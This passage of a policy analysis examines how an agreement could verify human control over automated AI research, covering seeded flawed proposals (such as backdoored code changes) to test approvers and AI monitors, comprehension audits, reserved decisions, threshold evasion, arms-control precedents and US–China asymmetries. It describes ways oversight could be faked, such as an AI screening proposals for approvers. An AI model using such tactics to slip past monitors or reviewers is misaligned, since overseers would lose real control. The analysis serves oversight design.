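Testers can check whether approvers use their own judgment by giving them proposals they ought to reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest hiding flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, among the agents' ordinary work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. For major decisions, testers would submit flawed proposals and count how many the approvers overrode.

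The US Transportation Security Administration already runs a similar test at airports by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories also have to process samples without being told the known results. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

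A test of an approver could be fairly short. Suppose the approver has to reject at least seven of ten flawed proposals. Someone who catches 90 per cent of flawed proposals would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and someone who tosses a coin about 17 per cent. The test also needs sound proposals, or an approver could pass by rejecting everything.

A developer could cheat on the test by warning the approvers or planting absurd flaws. It could also have another AI system screen the proposals and tell the approvers which to reject, so that they passed without thinking. Even an honest test probably overstates how much people catch, because they behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

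For an honest developer, the main burdens are the time experts spend inventing plausible flaws and the care needed to remove each one before it reaches a real model. The test is less practical for the biggest decisions, because a company starts so few large training runs that ten fake proposals would stand out. No government would let a rival's inspectors plant backdoors in its leading developer's code, so a domestic regulator or neutral body would have to run the tests, and the rival would have to trust the reported results.

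### Asking people to explain their work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test understanding more directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting that resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

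At least one person has to give an adequate answer about every important aspect of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for its research decisions. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. If the team fails, the developer must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands.

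The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share f of the work would fail and auditors choose n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A 99 per cent chance takes 17 audits if f is 25 per cent and 90 if f is 5 per cent. If five people attended each of 17 meetings, they would spend about 128 hours in total, which is little for a large developer. Preparation would take longer than the meetings, and slowing down enough to understand the agents' work could be a far greater burden. Auditors would also need extended access to source code and internal documents, which would make a foreign auditor very hard to accept.

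Researchers could study the work just before meeting the auditors, so auditors ask what they knew when they approved it and compare the answers with records from the time. A developer that hired people just to study and explain what agents had done would be harder to deal with, because those people could pass every audit without being able to stop an experiment. The audits test whether people understand the research, but not whether they control it. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier developer.

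### Reserved decisions and minimum review times

A list of reserved decisions would address control by naming the steps that only a person may authorise, such as choosing which version of a model to develop further. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent makes a reserved decision anyway.

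The simplest way to fake compliance is to let agents prepare everything and have an executive sign. A developer could also divide a large training run into stages that are each too small to need approval. If only a short list of decisions needed approval, an honest developer would lose little time. For a 90-day training run, one extra day of deliberation lengthens the project by about 1 per cent. A long list would slow the work much more, because agents would constantly stop to wait for permission.

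A minimum review time would stop the employee with the button from approving a job every 1.2 seconds. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may have to consider minimum levels of human involvement. But if each of the 24,000 daily jobs needed five minutes, the developer would have to employ 250 people full-time to review them. It would be more reasonable to require an hour for each of the 40 largest experiments in a week, which one person could review. She could still let the hour pass without reading the file, so a minimum time is only useful alongside a test of her judgment.

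### Reorganising to avoid the threshold

A developer can also stay below a threshold without faking any approvals, by changing how it organises or reports its research.

| Method of evasion | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|
| Splitting a project into parts that are too small to count | Aggregation: add together parts whose results feed one another |
| Moving work to a contractor or an ally | Attribute it to whoever funds it, directs it or receives the results |
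| Relabelling research as product work | Classify work by where its results go, not by the team's name |
| Pausing before an inspection | Average over several months, keep continuous logs and inspect at short notice |
| Stopping just short of the number | Start reporting duties well below the threshold and add an anti-circumvention clause |

Deciding which projects to count as one is hard because all the teams at a large company share some code. If sharing code were enough to join two projects, the whole company would become one project. A narrower rule would join two projects only when one uses the other's results to choose its next experiment. Four teams with 2,500 chips each would then count as one project with 10,000 chips if they used each other's results in this way.

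An agreement between two states also doesn't give either of them access to a laboratory in a third state. A state could require its developers to use only foreign contractors that keep the same records and admit inspectors. If an ally paid for its own research and later shared the results, the receiving state could report them when they arrived, but by then the automated work would be over.

Relabelling research as other work is easiest where a team does both. The agreement could presume that any agent with access to a frontier model's training code is doing research, unless the developer can show otherwise from its records.

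Averaging makes a pause less useful as a way to stay below the line. Suppose agents allocate 60 per cent of a developer's experimental compute for 11 weeks and none during the two weeks around an announced inspection. An inspector who looked only at those two weeks would record zero, but the 13-week average is 51 per cent. Averaging over a long period can also hide a short burst of automation. Five weeks at 100 per cent and 47 weeks at 20 per cent average less than 28 per cent over the year. The agreement should therefore limit the highest monthly figure as well as the average.

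An anti-circumvention clause would forbid arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid the threshold. It could cover tricks the drafters hadn't foreseen, including a convenient choice of weights or baseline. But purpose is hard to prove, since a company may hire contractors simply because they are cheaper. A suspicious government could also see circumvention in almost any reorganisation, which would cause the same false alarms as a vague threshold. A suspected breach should therefore lead to consultations rather than sabotage.

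All of these remedies depend on inspectors finding the project. Bodkin and colleagues accept that secret research could escape their audits, but argue that frontier work needs so much compute that a company's own controls would detect it. This argument addresses the risk of a rogue team, but not of a company whose managers are hiding the project from a foreign government.

A developer that stops at 49 per cent when the threshold is 50 may be complying, which is what a deterrent is supposed to achieve. A rival has more reason to worry about how quickly the developer could cross the threshold. A laboratory that relies on nominal sign-off could become fully automated by changing one permission, without new chips or layoffs, and the rival would get no warning. To prevent this, an agreement could count a decision as human only if the approver has the power to refuse and has recently passed a test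 with flawed proposals. Under that rule, a laboratory with only nominal sign-off would already be over the threshold.

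## How arms-control treaties made vague concepts measurable

A rule that treats a decision as human only if the approver could have refused it is a counting rule. Arms-control negotiators have used counting rules for a century because nobody could directly measure what each side feared, such as a stronger navy or a quick route to a bomb. They usually chose something they could count instead, but twice they left the central term undefined.

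| Agreement or talks | Concern | What states counted | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Strength of a navy | Weight of ships | 35,000 tons per battleship |
| ABM Treaty, 1972, as clarified in 1997 | Defence against strategic missiles | Speed and range of test targets | 5 km a second; 3,500 km |
| SALT II, 1979 | New missiles | Change in size or weight | 5% |
| New START, 2010 | Nuclear weapons on bombers | Bombers | One warhead each |
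| Nuclear safeguards | Material for a bomb | Kilograms | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | A quick route to a bomb | Uranium and centrifuges | One year |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Nuclear tests | No agreed measure | Zero |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Loss of human control | No agreed measure | None |

### Weighing warships

The strength of a warship depends on its guns, armour, speed, range and crew. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to use weight as a proxy for strength. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) capped new battleships at 35,000 tons each. It also limited each country's total battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy.

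A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the negotiators also had to decide what to count. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the Americans objected to including fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. An Italian ship built for short trips in the Mediterranean could have used the same tons for guns and armour. The compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship manned and armed for war but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water supplies the boilers). Every navy could calculate this weight, even though no ship ever went to sea in that condition.

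Designers soon exploited the wording. The British filled part of the torpedo protection on their new Nelson-class battleships with water that could serve as reserve feed water, so it didn't count toward the ships' tonnage. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier below that weight. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of 36,000 tons each, 3,000 over the limit. It justified the excess with a clause that let navies add that much to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines.

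Some navies also simply misreported their ships' weight. Japan officially listed its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but *Mogami Class* (1942), by the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, estimated 14,000. Japan had rebuilt the ships by then, so cheating may not explain the whole difference. The treaty required navies to exchange the dimensions of each new battleship or carrier but provided no inspectors. *Naval Gazing* estimates that a navy could hide about 30 per cent of extra weight by giving a false figure for how deep the ship sat in the water.

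The same five powers met in London in 1930 and fixed gaps in the first treaty. The new treaty covered small carriers. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended standard displacement to all surface warships and gave submarines a separate definition. The first treaty had capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed to build cruisers of the maximum size. The new treaty also limited total heavy cruiser tonnage, which EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. Capping each automated research project without capping the total might similarly lead to competition to build projects of the maximum size.

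### Missile defence and the speed of its targets

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because a state with a good enough defence might think it could attack safely. Some of the things the treaty limited were easy to count. According to NTI's summary, it allowed each country two sites, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each.

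Ordinary air-defence missiles were harder to deal with, since either side might secretly improve them until they could stop a nuclear warhead. The treaty therefore banned testing them "in an ABM mode", but didn't define the phrase. The two governments agreed on clarifications in 1978 and June 1985. In *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), the White House still concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the ban, but admitted that some of the evidence was insufficient to settle the question.

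In the 1990s both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, so they needed a way to distinguish these from strategic defences. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a defence would count as non-strategic if, in tests, its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second and its targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at about 7 kilometres a second.

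The drafters specified that speed was measured relative to the Earth, and that any interceptor based in space would count as faster than 3 kilometres a second, whatever its real speed. A missile that met the limits was "deemed" not to be a strategic defence. The two sides agreed to treat it as if it couldn't hit a strategic warhead, without having to agree that this was true.

A second statement, covering faster interceptors, set the same limits on targets and banned basing the interceptors in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that each country still had to decide for itself whether such systems complied. Neither statement ever took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

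### When a missile counts as new

The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each superpower to test and deploy one new type of intercontinental missile. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (FAS, 1979) defined a missile as new if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, its payload).

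The Soviet Union then tested two missiles, the SS-X-24 and the SS-25. The White House called the SS-25 a banned second new type, but the Soviets replied that it was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. According to *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, the Americans believed that the SS-13 had only half the SS-25's throw-weight, and the Soviets said the Americans had underestimated the older missile. A 5 per cent margin could not settle the dispute when the two sides disagreed about the baseline by a factor of two. Research speedup has the same weakness as a measure, because its baseline is also an estimate.

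The White House also argued that if the SS-25 was an existing type, its single warhead was too light. SALT II required the warhead on such a missile to weigh at least half the throw-weight. Because the two rules overlapped, it was harder to get around both with one explanation.

The Soviet Union also encrypted the data that its missiles broadcast during tests. SALT II restricted encryption only vaguely. *SALT Shakers* explains that both sides wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have required the United States to reveal what its intelligence services could intercept. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report.

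The dispute continued after SALT II ended. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that both honoured it until 1986, though the Reagan White House would have denied this. The 1991 START I treaty addressed the problem of evidence by requiring both sides to broadcast test data openly, exchange recordings and keep a shared database of each missile's characteristics.

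### One bomber, one warhead

START I also simplified warhead counting. Under the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, every missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed in the database. A missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number its owner had tested on that type. If the owner had tested a new type with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten, even if it carried three.

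New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles, and inspectors could check them. Bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting their warheads the same way would have given zero. The negotiators agreed instead to count each nuclear bomber as one warhead towards a limit of 1,550. A B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 60 B-52s counted as 60 warheads but could have carried 1,200.

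Critics objected that the rule rewarded a country for putting more of its weapons on bombers. A separate cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers limited how far a country could exploit this. Both sides could at least apply the rule without arguing about how many weapons a bomber might someday carry. Their main dispute was over which bombers to count. The United States had converted some B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, and Russia complained that it couldn't confirm that the conversions were permanent. The two governments hadn't settled this when the treaty expired in February 2026.

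### Enough material for a bomb

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. To decide how much missing material matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material that would be lost in manufacturing the bomb.

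The International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities" of nuclear material are conventions rather than physical limits. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in the 1990s critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a skilled state could build a bomb with far less. The agency kept its figures because inspectors need a stable threshold, even if it is somewhat too high.

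If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, measurement error alone could put its books off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and frequent checks. A better threshold for plutonium would not have exposed the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared sites. After inspectors found that programme, many states also accepted broader inspections in search of undeclared work.

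### How the Iran deal bought a year

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, is the closest precedent for a limit on AI research, because it restricted research as well as stockpiles. The powers wanted to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Iran accepted four main limits on enrichment.

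- For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for power stations. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent.
- For the same period it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.
- For ten years it would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1.
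- For ten years its enrichment research with uranium would involve only four advanced types of centrifuge and would not build up a stock of enriched uranium.

A rough calculation shows why these limits put Iran about a year away from one significant quantity of 90 per cent enriched uranium. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making that quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The permitted stockpile already represents about 940 of those units, which leaves 4,420. If each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so they would need a little under 12 months. Official estimates also had to allow for the time to rearrange the centrifuges and for any that Iran brought out of storage.

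Each limit depended on the others. With a large stock of 3.67 per cent uranium, Iran could have discarded more uranium-235 in the waste and needed only about 1,460 units, which the same centrifuges could supply in less than four months. With the small stockpile but centrifuges five times as productive, Iran would have needed just over two months. So the powers had to limit research into better centrifuges, even though research alone produces no bomb material.

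The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited research by specifying how many centrifuges of each type Iran could test together. Iran could link up to ten IR-4s, for example, but had to wait eight and a half years to test groups of up to 30 of the more advanced IR-6s and IR-8s. It also had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from its research back together, so that its engineers could learn from a test without keeping the enriched uranium.

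A separate section banned specific work on weapon design, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer or developing explosive-driven neutron sources. Some detonation systems and high-speed cameras have civilian uses, so Iran could use them if a Joint Commission of the parties approved and the work was open to monitoring. These rules were much harder to verify than the limits on centrifuges. In 2017 the head of the IAEA said the agency's tools for verifying them were limited, and Russia questioned whether the agency should be verifying them at all. Like a bomb simulation, an AI experiment can run unseen in an ordinary data centre.

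The Joint Commission also dealt with details that the negotiators had missed. Some enriched uranium was stuck in waste and laboratory equipment, and the commission agreed on when to treat it as unrecoverable and leave it out of the 300 kilograms. If inspectors and Iran disagreed about access to a suspicious site, a procedure would resolve the dispute within 24 days, and five of the commission's eight members could require Iran to give access.

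The limits worked while they lasted, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2023 American officials put its breakout time at about 12 days. Iran could have shipped its extra uranium abroad again, but its engineers would still have known what they had learned about advanced centrifuges.

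### Terms that states left undefined

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define an explosion. The nuclear powers had discussed allowing very small ones, but each had a different size in mind, and a total ban was easier to agree on than a size limit. The United States takes the ban to mean no self-sustaining chain reaction, so it continues experiments that stop short of one.

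The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's zero-yield limit is very hard to verify, because small enough tests can't be distinguished from permitted experiments at a distance. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the limit, which Russia denied. On-site inspections might help, but they require the treaty to be in force, and it never has been. A threshold of fully automated AI research has the same difficulty, because a rival would have to confirm that humans were not involved at all.

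A limit above zero can cause disputes too. An earlier treaty banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, and in 1985 the White House judged that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded that limit, despite uncertainty in the measurements. But this dispute was about a quantity that could be measured more accurately, and in 1990 the two sides agreed to let each other take readings at test sites.

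States entered 2026 without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons or a treaty on them, although diplomats had been discussing them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Many of them want to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders more freedom. The convention's expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its mandate required it to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

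China's position shows how a definition can be too narrow to matter. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon would have to meet several conditions at once to count as unacceptable, including no human intervention in the entire process and no way to stop the weapon after launch. No army would want a weapon that it couldn't stop, so a ban on those terms wouldn't make any army give up a weapon it wanted. A definition of automated research would be just as ineffective if adding a single human signature were enough to avoid it.

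### Devices worth copying

Negotiators made the most progress when they counted objects that were large, expensive and hard to hide. When a capability was invisible, they tied it to something a satellite could see. For example, SALT II required the Soviet Union to alter 31 bombers it used as tankers, so that visible differences showed they could no longer do a bomber's job. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI research, although their appearance doesn't show what they are computing.

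Counting by type saves inspectors from examining every item. Under SALT II, if a state had tested one launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of such missiles. Counting by type may suit AI even better than missiles, because copies of a model are identical. If one copy had run a closed loop of research, a treaty could treat every copy with the same tools and permissions as able to run one.

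Agreed statements let diplomats keep a treaty short and put the awkward details in a separate text. In a standing commission, they can write those statements and raise complaints privately. But the commission can't make a government cooperate. The White House reported in 1985 that it had raised all but two sensitive issues with Moscow, in the commission and elsewhere, and had received no satisfactory explanation.

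Allowing a margin of change prevents disputes over trivial differences, as long as the baseline is fixed. SALT II compared each missile with those tested by a set date. If it had compared each version with the one before, five successive increases of 5 per cent, each within the margin, would have made a missile 28 per cent heavier without it ever counting as a "new type".

### Where the analogy breaks down

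Warheads and centrifuges are separate objects, so a state has either 5,060 centrifuges or 5,061. A task passes from people to AI by degrees, and two honest raters may disagree about how automated it is. Counting rules can help, as they did with bombers, but somebody still has to observe the task.

Weapons also change slowly. A battleship took years to build, and the Washington treaty's signatories could wait eight years before holding a conference on new technology. Negotiators took 25 years to get from the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" to the three numbers of 1997. Anthropic's automation index, by contrast, rose steeply within six months. OpenAI imagines an automated laboratory producing a new generation of models in four weeks. The 24-day limit on disputes over access in Iran was short by diplomatic standards, but a dispute of that length would take up most of those four weeks.

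Arms inspectors could often check a declaration later because the ship or silo was still there. An AI agent's work leaves little evidence unless the developer keeps its logs, and the developer could edit those.

The biggest difference is how well science connects the proxy to the danger. The powers that negotiated with Iran could use the number of centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium to estimate how many months Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb, with a few assumptions open to dispute. Nobody can yet use the number of research agents, or the share of tasks automated, to estimate how long it would take a rival to gain a decisive lead. Governments could still agree on a numerical limit for automated research, as the naval powers did for ships, but they would have less reason to think that staying under it kept them safe.

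The parties to an AI treaty would also have to revise its numerical threshold far more often than parties to arms-control treaties did. A standing commission for AI might need to update its definitions with every generation of models, and each time it would need the consent of a government that expected the change to put it at a disadvantage.

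## How the measures would affect the United States and China

Before accepting a definition of automated research, each government will work out which country would meet it first. The United States would be first by most measures, because its developers have more chips and probably more research agents. But China would be first by some measures, and the order can change just because a limit is written in per cent instead of megawatts.

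### Where the two countries stand

The widest gap between the United States and China is in computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch's records, and China had about 15 per cent. These figures are rough because the records covered only a small part of the world's AI supercomputers.

American export controls help maintain the gap, and the US government is still tightening them. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

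Chinese sources openly acknowledge the shortage. In the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) lists advanced training chips, software and basic research talent as China's weak points, and electricity, industry and data as its strengths. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang said that serving customers took up most of his company's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

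The two countries are closer in their numbers of researchers. Using papers from a leading 2022 conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of top AI researchers worked at American institutions and 28 per cent at Chinese ones, although nearly half of the whole group had taken their first degrees in China. The count is old, and it measures published work, not the staff of frontier developers.

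Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary widely. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), researchers at Chinese laboratories say they are "months or more" behind. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said in January that the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Yet 36Kr (2026) wrote in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had equalled or beaten leading American models on several core measures. Such comparisons leave out any better models that developers use only internally.

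Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They include GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at release, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The US government can therefore test a leading Chinese model on its own computers, but the Chinese government can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Open weights also make a threshold harder to apply to China, because a company that has never trained a frontier model could download one and use it to run research agents.

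### Chinese plans for self-improving AI

The best figures on the use of research agents come from American companies. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research, and OpenAI reports 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday. Chinese developers have described their projects and ambitions more than the share of research done by agents, so the two countries are hard to compare.

Zhipu has been the most outspoken. In a July memo, Tang listed "fully self training" as a research goal, along with agents that review code and allocate resources on their own, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. In September the company said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a self-training system.

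Tang also announced a first result that month. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports that AI working autonomously on a cluster of 100,000 chips tripled the cluster's throughput (the work it handles in a given time) in less than two weeks. The figure comes from the company itself. If the gain applied to all the cluster's work, it would be equivalent to adding 200,000 chips. A developer that can't buy more chips has an especially strong reason to automate this kind of work.

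Other developers have similar plans. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The developers of MiniMax 2.7 said that their model updates its memory and builds skills while running training experiments. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang considers self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI but warns of new risks for human oversight.

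Chinese expectations of where automated AI research leads may differ from American ones. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that Chinese scientists generally don't envision a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI, but not superintelligence. If so, the Chinese government may see less reason to treat automated research as an emergency.

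In September, Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and elsewhere also proposed their own five-stage scale of AI self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then starts to choose how to improve itself, and at the last stage it keeps refining the methods of improvement. An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and successor systems inherit it.

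Epoch AI's automation levels measure human involvement instead. Suppose an AI system runs a training procedure every night, exactly as engineers designed it, with nobody watching. It would be at level 5, the highest, on this American scale, but only at the first stage of the Chinese one. If each government used its own country's scale, they could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it was close to the threshold.

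### Two invented states and two caps

Suppose state A has 1,000 megawatts of AI computing power and uses 10 per cent of it for research agents. State B has 100 megawatts and uses 50 per cent. The governments consider two caps on the computing power used for research agents, one at 75 megawatts and one at 30 per cent of each state's total.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000 MW | 100 MW |
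| Used by research agents | 100 MW (10%) | 50 MW (50%) |
| With a cap of 75 MW | Must cut 25 MW | May add 25 MW |
| With a cap of 30% | May add 200 MW | Must cut 20 MW |

Only A exceeds the absolute cap, and only B exceeds the percentage cap. The percentage cap would let A use up to 300 megawatts for research agents but limit B to 30. B would have to switch off two-fifths of its agents, even though A was already running twice as many as B.

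Each state could reasonably argue for the cap that suited it. A could argue that B's research depends much more on AI and is therefore closer to full automation. B could argue that the danger comes from the absolute amount of automated research, and that A does more of it.

The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. If B's chips do half as many operations per watt as A's, B's 50 megawatts of agents do only as much work as 25 megawatts of A's. A cap of 75 megawatts would allow B half as much work as A. China has plenty of electricity but has trouble getting the most efficient chips, so it would have good reason to prefer a cap measured in operations. A rival could estimate power more easily from outside, but a cap in megawatts would favour the United States.

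State A resembles the United States in having far more compute, but China may not resemble State B in every respect. If other Chinese developers also use most of their compute to serve customers, as Lin said Alibaba does, a percentage cap might not constrain China either.

### Which country each measure would catch first

The United States would probably cross a task-share threshold first. Anthropic would already have crossed one set at 25 per cent of tasks led by AI. It is harder to predict which country would first trigger a flag for closed loops. A Chinese developer could trigger it by handing one line of research entirely to agents, even if AI still led only a small share of its tasks overall. Zhipu's work on its cluster might qualify if AI also chose what to try.

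A threshold based on code share would bind American companies first, since several have already passed 50 per cent. But Chinese developers sell strong coding models and could follow quickly.

Research speedup looks like another threshold that the United States would meet first, because Anthropic says it has reached a twofold speedup, but a country that is behind can appear to speed up just by catching up. Suppose country B starts the year 12 months behind country A and ends it six months behind. A has advanced by 12 months and B by 18, so B has moved 1.5 times as fast as A, perhaps only by copying published methods. A new supply of chips could have the same effect. Beijing might reasonably refuse a measure under which ordinary Chinese engineering success could count as a sign of runaway AI.

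Either A or B could have the higher labour ratio. If A has 4,000 researchers and 100 megawatts of agents, it has 25 kilowatts per researcher. If B has 1,000 researchers and 50 megawatts, it has 50 kilowatts per researcher. Assuming equally efficient chips, B then has half as many agents as A but twice the ratio. Small, well-equipped laboratories would reach the threshold first, whichever country they were in.

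An absolute cap on research-agent compute would almost certainly constrain the United States before China. If the cap were instead on the share of experiments that agents choose for themselves, whether a company exceeded it would depend on how the company manages its agents. A cautious American developer with a million agents could stay below the cap while a small Chinese developer exceeded it.

Rules on human approval also depend more on management than on size, but the burden would be unequal. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists safety evaluation among the uses of compute that China's chip shortage affects. If tests and AI monitors needed 5 megawatts in each of the two invented states, they would take 0.5 per cent of A's compute and 5 per cent of B's.

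A capability test would be unequal in a different way, because American evaluators could repeat it on a Chinese open-weight model at any time, while Chinese evaluators would need an American company's permission to test its models. China could call the test unfair, and the United States could answer that Chinese companies chose to publish their models.

### Why both sides may fear the same line

The leading state has a reason to resist a definition that it will meet first. Suppose state A is 12 months ahead of state B, and both agree to stop at the same level of automation. If A reaches that level in January and stops, B will catch up the following January, and A will have lost its lead. A would also have to open its records for that year, while B had little to disclose.

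B, the follower, may object because it expects a freeze. If both states stop where they are today, A keeps its 12-month lead and may even widen it by using its extra chips for any research the agreement still allows. A common ceiling would threaten that lead by letting B catch up. But even a ceiling may seem like a freeze to B if export controls make it doubt that it will ever get enough chips to reach that level.

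Officials on both sides talk as if the other side's proposals were a trick. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In September 2026, Trump similarly said that unnamed opponents "want to stop our progress" because America was ahead of China.

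After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, the nationalist Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reacted with the same suspicion, alleging a "hidden agenda". According to Vesti.bg, citing Newsweek, the paper pointed to recommendations that would cut China off from advanced American hardware and know-how. China has some grounds for this complaint, because a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would leave the leader ahead, but that doesn't show that the worry about safety is insincere.

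The analyst Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the narrow gap between the two countries makes cooperation harder, according to VOA. China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that had no hope of catching up might accept a limit more readily, as Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922.

### What each government says it wants

In Peru in November 2024, before the current talks, the two governments agreed on one limit, which was to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi added a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks scheduled for November. InfoCom points out that the White House announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

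The United States and China have had trouble agreeing even on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" means fake. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

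The word "superintelligence" could cause real trouble in a treaty, because researchers normally use it for AI far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for all AI. A rule on "super intelligence research" could cover every AI company under the White House's definition and none under the researchers'. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an American executive order of 29 September gave agencies 60 days to write a definition. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new label as a change of words that did nothing about AI's economic shortcomings.

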